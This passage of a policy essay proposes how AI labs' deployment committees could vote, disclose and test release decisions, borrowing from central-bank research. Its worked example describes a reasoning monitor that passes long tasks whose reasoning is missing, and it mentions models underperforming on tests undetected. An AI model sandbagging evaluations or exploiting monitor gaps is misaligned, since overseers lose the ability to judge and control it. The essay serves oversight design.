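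The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because Meade and Stasavage measured only disagreement, so they could detect harm from publicity but not a benefit. The studies also agree less about dissent than they seem to. Hansen and colleagues used members' choice of topics to estimate how likely each was to dissent, and on average that likelihood did not clearly change after 1993. It fell only for newcomers compared with veterans. Meade and Stasavage's method of reading what members said about the proposal is more direct, but Hansen and colleagues' comparison between members accounts better for changes in the economy.

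Influence is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a newcomer with statistics may steer the discussion without improving the decision. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate accuracy itself, using 5,570 recommendations that members of the Fed's rate-setting committee made at 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. The Fed's governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time before members expected publication, and about ten percentage points less afterwards. Disagreement fell by less than half as much among the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. Yet Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that members recommended the right policy more often when they expected publication. Members who wanted to look competent and unbiased restrained their usual leaning towards high or low rates, and the benefit outweighed the harm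 from conformity.

That is encouraging, but nobody can observe which interest rate was right. Iaryczower and colleagues inferred it from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations, so the result depends on their model. Publicity also reduced mistakes in recessions but increased them in booms, with an overall improvement when both kinds of mistake counted equally. A lab's two kinds of mistake are far from equal, so it would need to know which one publicity reduces. If its committee's strongest bias is toward launching, an outside audience might well restrain that bias, though no one has tested this.

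In the 1993 episode, members changed their behaviour at once, although nobody outside would read their words for five years. This suggests that delaying publication can protect a lab's technical secrets but won't keep members candid. Publicity also helped most when members presented prepared facts and did most harm when they debated, so a lab could record the two differently. Its minutes could name who reported each test result, then summarise the arguments for and against release without names.

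### Reforms since 2014

In 2014 the Bank of England asked Warsh to review its openness. The Bank's reforms included publishing only part of its transcripts, which leaves members some discussion that nobody will read later. In 2025 the Bank disclosed more by adding a statement from each member to its minutes. These statements give readers the reasons for each vote, but members may become less willing to change their minds once they have defended a view in print.

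The Reserve Bank of Australia chose to protect its members more by publishing the count of votes without names, which it has done since 2025. In July 2025 its board left rates unchanged by six votes to three, and at its next meeting it cut them unanimously. Outsiders could therefore learn something useful from the July count about where the board was heading, without learning who had dissented.

Both banks decide on rates only about eight times a year, so it is too early to tell whether either reform has made decisions better or worse. Hays writes in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes He Has* that Meade now expects Warsh to seek more open debate in Federal Reserve meetings.

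### What labs disclose

AI labs publish far less about their decisions than any of these banks do. A system card gives a model's test results and the company's conclusion, but not how many people agreed with it.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's four-person Safety and Security Committee, declined to say in an interview whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. In the same interview, reported in O'Brien (2025), *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*, he said the committee could request delays until the company had taken certain safety measures.

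OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details of such a case confidential, but answering yes or no would have revealed no dangerous information. The question matters because California and Delaware had just made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements on OpenAI's new corporate structure. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that the commitments could be a very big deal or "just be the words on paper". Outsiders can't tell which while the committee's record is secret. OpenAI later announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a lab can disclose a hold.

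Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Staff experts write the report and collect colleagues' criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with the report and the criticism. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

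Anthropic may redact the public version for legal, intellectual property, public safety or privacy reasons, but it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full text, which is a useful check because they can notice if the public version is misleading.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that can roughly replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and also leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. In March 2026, Williams and Freund objected in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new system still relied largely on self-reporting, with Anthropic judging its own progress and choosing its own redactions. Anthropic partly answered this the following month. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the Trust can now request an outside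 review of any Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers.

The reviewers are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost unredacted version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions. Anthropic can't stop them from publishing criticism as long as they leave out confidential details. But the Trust can also ask for a private review, and the public would not learn what it found.

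Such a review can find a weak argument that a unanimous committee missed, while minutes would only record that everyone accepted it. But a Risk Report presents a single company view. If four of nine experts had opposed a release, the report could still be well argued, and a reviewer who saw only the report would not learn of the split. Reviewers can learn more about internal disagreement if they see the underlying material. METR could report the more worrying first answers in Anthropic's staff survey only because it had access to the details. Anthropic could get much of the benefit of minutes by sending its reviewers the internal criticism that already goes to the board.

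The timing also differs, because Risk Reports don't accompany each release and a reviewer with 30 days to comment may finish after customers have started using a model. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

### Reasons to keep the record secret

The best reason for secrecy is that a committee's minutes may contain instructions for causing harm. If a red-teamer explained how to get past a safeguard, nobody should publish the explanation while the method works, and some biological details should never be published. This justifies removing those passages from the committee's published reasons, but not hiding the vote count, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

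A full record is also a security risk, because it lists the weak points that most worry the lab's own experts, and every extra copy could be stolen. An outside body could read the record on the lab's premises instead of taking a copy, much as OpenAI already hosts outside assessors.

Labs also worry about lawsuits. O'Brien mentions a wrongful-death case that parents in California brought against OpenAI over their son's suicide. In such a case, it would hurt the lab if its minutes showed that a committee member had predicted the harm. But courts can often order a company to hand over unpublished documents, so keeping minutes secret offers only partial protection. The surest way to keep doubts out of court is not to write them down, but then the chief executive and the board can't read them either. A record can also help a lab's defence by showing that it took a warning seriously and had reasons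 to go ahead. Sharing documents with outsiders may weaken a company's legal right to keep them confidential, and Anthropic allows itself to withhold material from reviewers for this reason.

Competitors could learn about training methods and launch plans from a detailed record, but most of that information loses its value within months, as newer models replace the one under discussion. Damage to the lab's reputation is a harder problem. A lab that reports a vote of six to three may look more reckless than a rival that reports nothing, even if the rival never held a vote. Honesty therefore puts the first lab to publish at a disadvantage, which is an argument for requiring all labs to make the same disclosure.

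### Publishing in stages

A lab could meet most of these objections by releasing different parts of the record at different times.

| When | What | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the release | Count of votes without names, and whether the chief executive followed the recommendation | Everyone |
| Same day | Named votes, estimates, minutes, written dissents and the reports | An outside body |
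| Six months later | Main reasons for and against, without names and with every redaction marked | Everyone |

The vote count would be useful even without members' reasons, because outsiders could track it across releases. Suppose each of nine members independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a typical release. All nine would then approve 63% of the time, and ten unanimous votes in a row would have only about a 1% chance. A lab that reported such a run would have to explain why its members never disagree. Publishing whether the chief executive followed the vote would also make it harder to override a hold quietly.

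Leaving out the names only partly protects members. A vote of nine to nil reveals how everybody voted, and after a vote of eight to one colleagues will guess who objected. Fehrler and Hughes did not test publishing a count without names, so its effect on candour is unknown. By Visser and Swank's argument, members might still agree beforehand to vote unanimously, to make the whole committee look competent. Sealed first votes make this harder, but they can't prevent private talks. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, recalled that the chair used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting and explain which decision he was leaning towards. A very small committee might do better to publish a combined count every quarter, although this would hide which release divided it.

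The six-month delay protects technical details and gives engineers time to repair safeguards. If a weakness is still open after six months, the lab should withhold the passage describing it and mark the gap. The lab might write a flattering summary long after the event, so the outside body should compare it with the full record and state publicly whether the summary is fair, as Anthropic's reviewers do with redactions.

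Giving an outside body the full record immediately is the most valuable stage, because that body could warn the board while the lab can still restrict the model. It should also encourage members to prepare, since someone competent will read what they said. Members may still perform for this smaller audience, but they have less reason to if the body has no say over their jobs and is barred from telling management who said what. At OpenAI, the board's own committee can't fill this role because it belongs to the organisation whose decisions are under review. Reviewers approved by a body like Anthropic's Trust could fill it, as could a regulator with enough technical staff. The reports that labs must already send regulators by law would not be enough unless they included the votes and dissents.

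Under the scheme, OpenAI would have added a line or two to its Astra launch notice of 3 September 2026, giving the Safety Advisory Group's vote count and stating whether the chief executive had followed the vote. If the group never voted, OpenAI would have had to say so. A summary of the arguments would be due in March 2027, including members' views on the finding that Astra could underperform in tests without being detected.

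## A complete procedure, worked through on one release

A deployment committee needs a procedure that busy people can finish before a launch. It can borrow much of that procedure from the designs economists have published for interest-rate committees and those AI governance researchers have published for ethics boards at some technology companies.

### Three published designs

*Robust Design Principles for Monetary Policy Committees* (Archer and Levin, 2018) sets out eleven principles for central banks. Gai adapted several of them for a review of Australia's central bank. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier mostly list a company's options instead of recommending one design, because they think the right choice depends on the company.

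| | Archer and Levin | Gai | Schuett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Five, or somewhat more for variety | Six | More members for more cases |
| Terms | Staggered, non-renewable, longer than the political cycle | One term of at most five years | No set length |
| Outsiders | A substantial share | Four of the six | Either a separate body or a group of employees |
| Voting | Rules that limit any one member's influence | Opinions recorded before discussion, chair speaks last | A list of choices, such as majority, quorum and abstention |

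The designs agree most about protecting members from removal. Archer and Levin would allow removal only for malfeasance or grossly inadequate performance. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a special reason, and would never let a company remove a member for a decision it disliked.

They conflict on size, partly because the committees do different work. Most of the ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at have between 10 and 20 members. The largest, Meta's Oversight Board, has 22. It rules on individual Facebook and Instagram posts, so it can divide its cases among its members. A deployment committee judges one model at a time and has less need for so many people.

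The case for outsiders is also less settled than the table suggests. Gai wants them in the majority, but cites research in which outsiders' lower expertise cancelled the benefit of their different views. All three designs are based on case studies and experience, and nobody has tested any of them as a whole.

### Which releases need a full review

The procedure takes each member about two days of reading and half a day of meetings. A nine-member committee therefore spends more than 22 working days on each release, and releases are frequent. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. By the end of the month it had added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

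A lab can keep the workload manageable by sorting releases by risk.

| Review | Which releases | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Full | A test score near or above a preset level, new tools, longer unattended work, wider access to restricted abilities, or a weaker safeguard | All nine members |
| Short | A somewhat more capable model with none of these features | Three members drawn at random, any of whom can demand a full review |
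| Record only | The same model and safeguards under a new name, price or design | Safety staff |

Under these rules, an always-on agent like dots would get a full review even if the committee had already approved the model it is built on, because the agent may work unattended for far longer than the version the committee saw.

Product teams will want their launches in the bottom row, so someone else should do the sorting, and any committee member should be able to move a release up. The lab should also give some of the record-only releases a full review afterwards. Suppose staff put 40 releases in that row and five belonged higher. The chance of finding at least one of the five would be 43% if the lab checked four releases at random and 78% if it checked ten.

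### The committee and its two evidence packs

The lab, model and figures in this example are all invented. A lab wants to release a coding agent that can work alone for up to 24 hours. The agent is close to the lab's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so it gets a full review. The lab may release it if either its capability is below the threshold or its safeguards are sufficient. The board decided beforehand that the chance of releasing an unsafe model must be below 1%.

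The committee has nine members, five employees and four people from outside the lab. The board appoints them for single three-year terms, and three seats change hands each year. Release requires at least six members to accept the same ground for it, however many attend. If the rule were two thirds of those present, four members could release the model at a meeting of six. An absent or abstaining member therefore counts against release, so the lab allows remote voting to avoid needless holds.

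Finding four qualified outsiders is hard. Even the Bank of England, which can recruit from abroad, has struggled to keep up the quality of its committee. Gai recounts that in 2000 a parliamentary committee complained that members of "Arsenal or Manchester United standard" were giving way to players from the lower leagues. Labs could share outsiders. Schuett and colleagues point out that an external board could work for several companies and build up expertise. But a blind spot in one shared member would affect several labs at once.

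A lab could also keep a wider pool of advisers who don't vote. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders to work closely with its teams. Language models are a poorer substitute for human advisers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests panels of language models as risk estimators, cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios agreed only moderately with people's and had a positive bias.

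The members receive two evidence packs from teams that designed their tests separately. Archer and Levin describe what can happen when a committee receives only one. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voted ten to nil to leave rates unchanged. Its members' views were broadly in line with the staff's forecast, which implied odds of roughly 50 to 1 against unemployment exceeding 7% at the end of 2009. Unemployment was about 10% by then.

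The first pack comes from the lab's own testers. The agent wrote working attacks for 9 of 20 recently discovered flaws, just short of the preset level of 10. It refused to attempt three others, which would raise the score to 12 if counted as successes. The pack has to give both figures, because how refusals are counted can decide whether a model passes. On one biology test, for example, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%, but 90% once OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The pack also reports that the lab's automatic monitor, which reads the agent's written reasoning, stopped 490 of 500 simulated attacks, or 98%. All of those attacks took less than an hour.

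An outside team prepared the second pack over three weeks. The team got the agent to break into a hardened network in two of ten attempts. They mention in an appendix that on tasks longer than six hours, the agent's reasoning was missing from the record 30% of the time.

Something similar happened in practice when the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. These were the summaries that outside users receive, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's own monitors lacked access to the reasoning. The institute also had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. A lab should therefore agree on a minimum testing period with the outside team before it sets a launch date.

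Bringing in outsiders increases the risk of leaks. The lab can have them read the packs on its premises, and it can also give them less reason to leak. Gai describes how central bankers sometimes speak to the markets before a meeting to push colleagues towards a decision. An outsider who can take an objection straight to the board has less need to do this, and if the lab is going to publish the vote count anyway, leaking the result does little harm. Some risk will remain, as it does with employees.

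### Sealed estimates

After reading both packs, each member privately estimates the probability that the model has crossed the threshold and the probability that, if it has, the safeguards are insufficient. Members write a short reason for each estimate and send their answers to the board's secretary.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the IDEA protocol described earlier to AI risks and likewise calls for experts to give written reasons with their first estimates.

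Experts will put numbers on such risks if asked, though some members may object that nobody can. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Such estimates may be inaccurate, but a committee that gives none still has to decide, and nobody can check its reasoning afterwards.

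A member accepts a ground for release only if they put the chance that it is false below the board's limit of 1%. Requiring one ground to meet that limit by itself is safer than multiplying each member's two answers to get the chance that both grounds fail, because a single mistake could make both answers too low. For instance, if the model hid its abilities during testing, it may also be better at evading the monitor than anyone thinks.

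On the first question, the nine answers range from 5% to 70%. A member accepts that the model is under the threshold only if their answer is below 1%, so no member accepts this. The release therefore depends entirely on the safeguards. Seven of the nine members put the chance that the safeguards are insufficient below 1%, so the committee would release the model if it stopped here.

Members may also misstate their estimates to get the result they want. Counting votes limits the damage. A member whose real estimate is 3% gains nothing by writing 30%, because both are above the limit. Exaggerating would matter much more if the lab averaged the answers. A member who believes 0.8% can still write 2% to block a release, and one who believes 2% can write 0.8% to help it pass. But with a quota of six, one such member seldom decides the outcome, and the written reasons make a made-up number harder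 to defend.

### The discussion that changes the verdict

At the start of the meeting, before anyone sees the estimates, each member reports any relevant facts missing from the packs, even if they seem harmless. An engineer on the committee mentions that when the monitor receives no reasoning for a task, it records the task as clean. The lab chose this setting to avoid false alarms, and the other members note it without seeing why it matters.

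The secretary then shows all the estimates without names. According to Gai, members of the Federal Reserve's committee do something similar four times a year, when they write down their own views on interest rates before a meeting and the Fed later publishes them as a chart of dots. In the invented case, eight of the estimates for the safeguards are between 0.2% and 3%, and one is 12%.

Discussion starts with the lowest and highest estimates, because the members who gave them have either misread something or noticed something. The secretary reads out the reasons for both, so those members don't have to identify themselves. The member who estimated 0.2% relied on the monitor's 98% success rate. The member who estimated 12% had read the appendix to the second pack and asked what the monitor does when the reasoning is missing.

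The engineer has already answered that question. In 30% of long tasks, the monitor has nothing to read and lets the task through. If it stops 98% of attacks in the other 70%, it stops only about 69% of attacks in long tasks. The lab's testers missed this because all their attacks were short. The outside team had found that the monitor sometimes had nothing to read, but didn't know what it did in those cases.

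The other members speak in random order and the chair speaks last. This rule has a drawback, which the Fed's September 2008 meeting also illustrates. Only the chair, Ben Bernanke, suggested that a recession had probably begun, and he waited until all the others had given their views to say so. Sealed estimates would have put his view in front of the committee from the start, without the chair's authority attached.

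Everyone now answers the two questions again in private.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Members who accept that the model is below the threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Estimates that the safeguards are insufficient (%) | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 3, 12 | 0.6, 0.8, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 |
| Average estimate | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Members who accept that the safeguards suffice | 7 | 2 |
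| Verdict with a quota of six | Release | Hold |

Any quota below eight votes would have missed the problem in the first round, and requiring eight would hold back many safe models too. The average, 2.0%, was above the limit and would have caught it, but only because of one number that nobody had yet explained. Through discussion, the committee identified a specific fault that engineers could fix.

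### Dissents and the chief executive's decision

The two members who still favour release each write a one-page dissent. One predicts that fewer than one customer in a thousand will run a task longer than six hours in the first two months. The chief executive replies in writing that this is probably true but irrelevant, because an attacker who learned of the gap would choose long tasks.

The chief executive accepts the hold but asks whether the lab could release a version that stops every task after one hour, the longest duration the monitor's tests covered. The time limit is a changed safeguard, so the committee may consider it, with the earlier vote attached to the proposal. The next morning, eight members agree that the safeguards are sufficient for the limited version. The ninth dissents, estimating a 30% chance that within 60 days outsiders will find a way to link short tasks into a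 long attack. The chief executive replies with a plan to test for such attacks and releases the limited version. Engineers fix the monitor 11 days later, and the full version goes back to the committee.

The procedure took the lab one day and delayed a feature that some customers wanted. But it kept the lab from releasing an agent whose monitor missed almost a third of long attacks.

Suppose the chief executive had wanted to release the 24-hour version anyway. In this lab, the chief executive can hold a model the committee has approved, after giving written reasons, but needs the board's consent to release one that fell short of the quota. A rule that Schuett and colleagues suggest would suit this case: a board of directors could override the committee if it reached the same majority, which here would be two thirds of the directors. The chief executive would have to send them the vote, the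 dissents, a personal estimate of the risk and the reason for rejecting the committee's estimate.

At a lab where the committee only advises, the chief executive could release the model without asking the board. The same document should still go to the directors before the launch, and they have to read it and be willing to act. Archer and Levin quote a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, who said that before the 2008 crisis the Bank's oversight body "was largely out of the loop".

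The most serious objection to the procedure is that a chief executive who can replace the committee's members can ignore them. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, makes this criticism of OpenAI, where the board is supposed to check the chief executive but gets its information from groups whose members the chief executive controls. Caputo proposes protecting those members from removal, having the board ratify their appointments, and setting aside money for their work that doesn't depend on the company's growth, but concedes that these protections would slow decisions and use resources.

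Formal protections help, but even strong ones fail if breaking them has no consequences. In 1992 Venezuela gave its central bank's board members staggered six-year terms and allowed their dismissal only for grave malfeasance. When a banking crisis began in January 1994, the government pressed the bank to pay for the rescue. Archer and Levin report that its head and two other board members soon resigned, and the government replaced them with people who would carry out its policies. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, gained much of its independence in 1951 through an agreement with the Treasury, without any new law.

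A lab could discourage its chief executive from removing members early by promising to announce any early departure within a week and letting the departing member give the board an account of the reasons. Few labs seem close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most providers lacked any mechanism for independent oversight of their safety decisions and kept discretion at key points. At a lab where the chief executive appoints and removes members freely, the procedure would still have uncovered the faulty monitor, but it would not have stopped a chief executive who wanted to launch despite knowing about it.

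### Scoring the committee's forecasts

A lab that adopts this procedure should check whether it works. Catastrophes are too rare to show this, so members should also forecast the answers to questions that will be settled within 90 days of a release. Three suitable questions are whether anyone will find a serious way around the safeguards, whether an outside evaluator will report a higher capability than the lab did, and whether the lab will have an incident it must report to a regulator. The lab has to define "serious" and "higher" in advance, and someone outside the product team should judge the results.

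The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a member gave the three events chances of 30%, 20% and 5%, and only the first happened. The score is

[(0.30 − 1)² + (0.20 − 0)² + (0.05 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.0025) / 3 = 0.18.

Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, so this member did somewhat better than that, despite being too confident in the safeguards.

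The Brier score, where lower is better, also discourages exaggeration. A member who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by writing 20%, but 0.25 by writing 50%. The score can't discourage exaggeration about whether a model is safe, because that question may never be settled. The lab should use the scores only for feedback, because if it gave a prize for the best score, members might make extreme forecasts in the hope of beating everyone else.

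It would take years to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. Each member makes 36 forecasts a year across twelve full reviews. If the difference between two members' scores typically varies by about 0.2 from one forecast to the next, the lab would need around 180 forecasts, or five years, to confirm an average difference of 0.03, and by then every member's three-year term would have ended. The committee's pooled record is more useful. If serious ways around the safeguards appear after half of all releases and the members' average forecast is 20%, the lab learns within a year or two that its committee is too optimistic.

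This record would cover only the models the committee released. The lab should also have its outside testers keep attacking held models for the same 90 days. Otherwise the committee would never find out which holds were unnecessary.

### Testing the procedure itself

Severe events are so rare that labs can learn almost nothing from them. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious enough that OpenAI started rewriting its safety rules, but it fell far below the company's definition of severe harm. Even if each release had a 1% chance of causing a severe event, a lab that did 60 full reviews in five years and released every model would have a 55% chance of seeing none.

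The lab can learn more by having a fresh panel judge old releases blind, with the model's name, the date and the outcome removed from the evidence packs. If the panel often disagrees with the original committee, the verdicts depend too much on who is voting. The lab needs to choose difficult cases. If both groups approve 85% of releases, they would agree on about 75% of them even if they voted at random, so matching verdicts on 15 of 20 old releases would be no better than chance. Panel members may also recognise a famous model even after these details are removed.

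Some of the old packs should contain a planted fault, such as a monitor that nobody tested on long tasks. This is the most direct way to measure how often a committee notices a dangerous release. If the committee catches 16 of 20 planted faults, its true rate is probably between 56% and 94%. That range is wide, but a lab could get the estimate in a few months and might never get one from real disasters.

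Finally, the lab could vary the procedure at random on low-stakes launches. Half of the three-member panels might seal their first estimates while the other half talk openly from the start. If 20% of ordinary launches need a safety fix within 90 days, the lab would need about 200 launches in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 10%. Several labs could pool their results to reach that number sooner. A single lab could measure something more frequent, such as how many relevant facts members mention that are missing from the evidence packs. The lab should not experiment on full reviews, so it would have to assume that findings from three-member panels judging minor updates also apply to nine-member committees judging a dangerous model a week before its launch.
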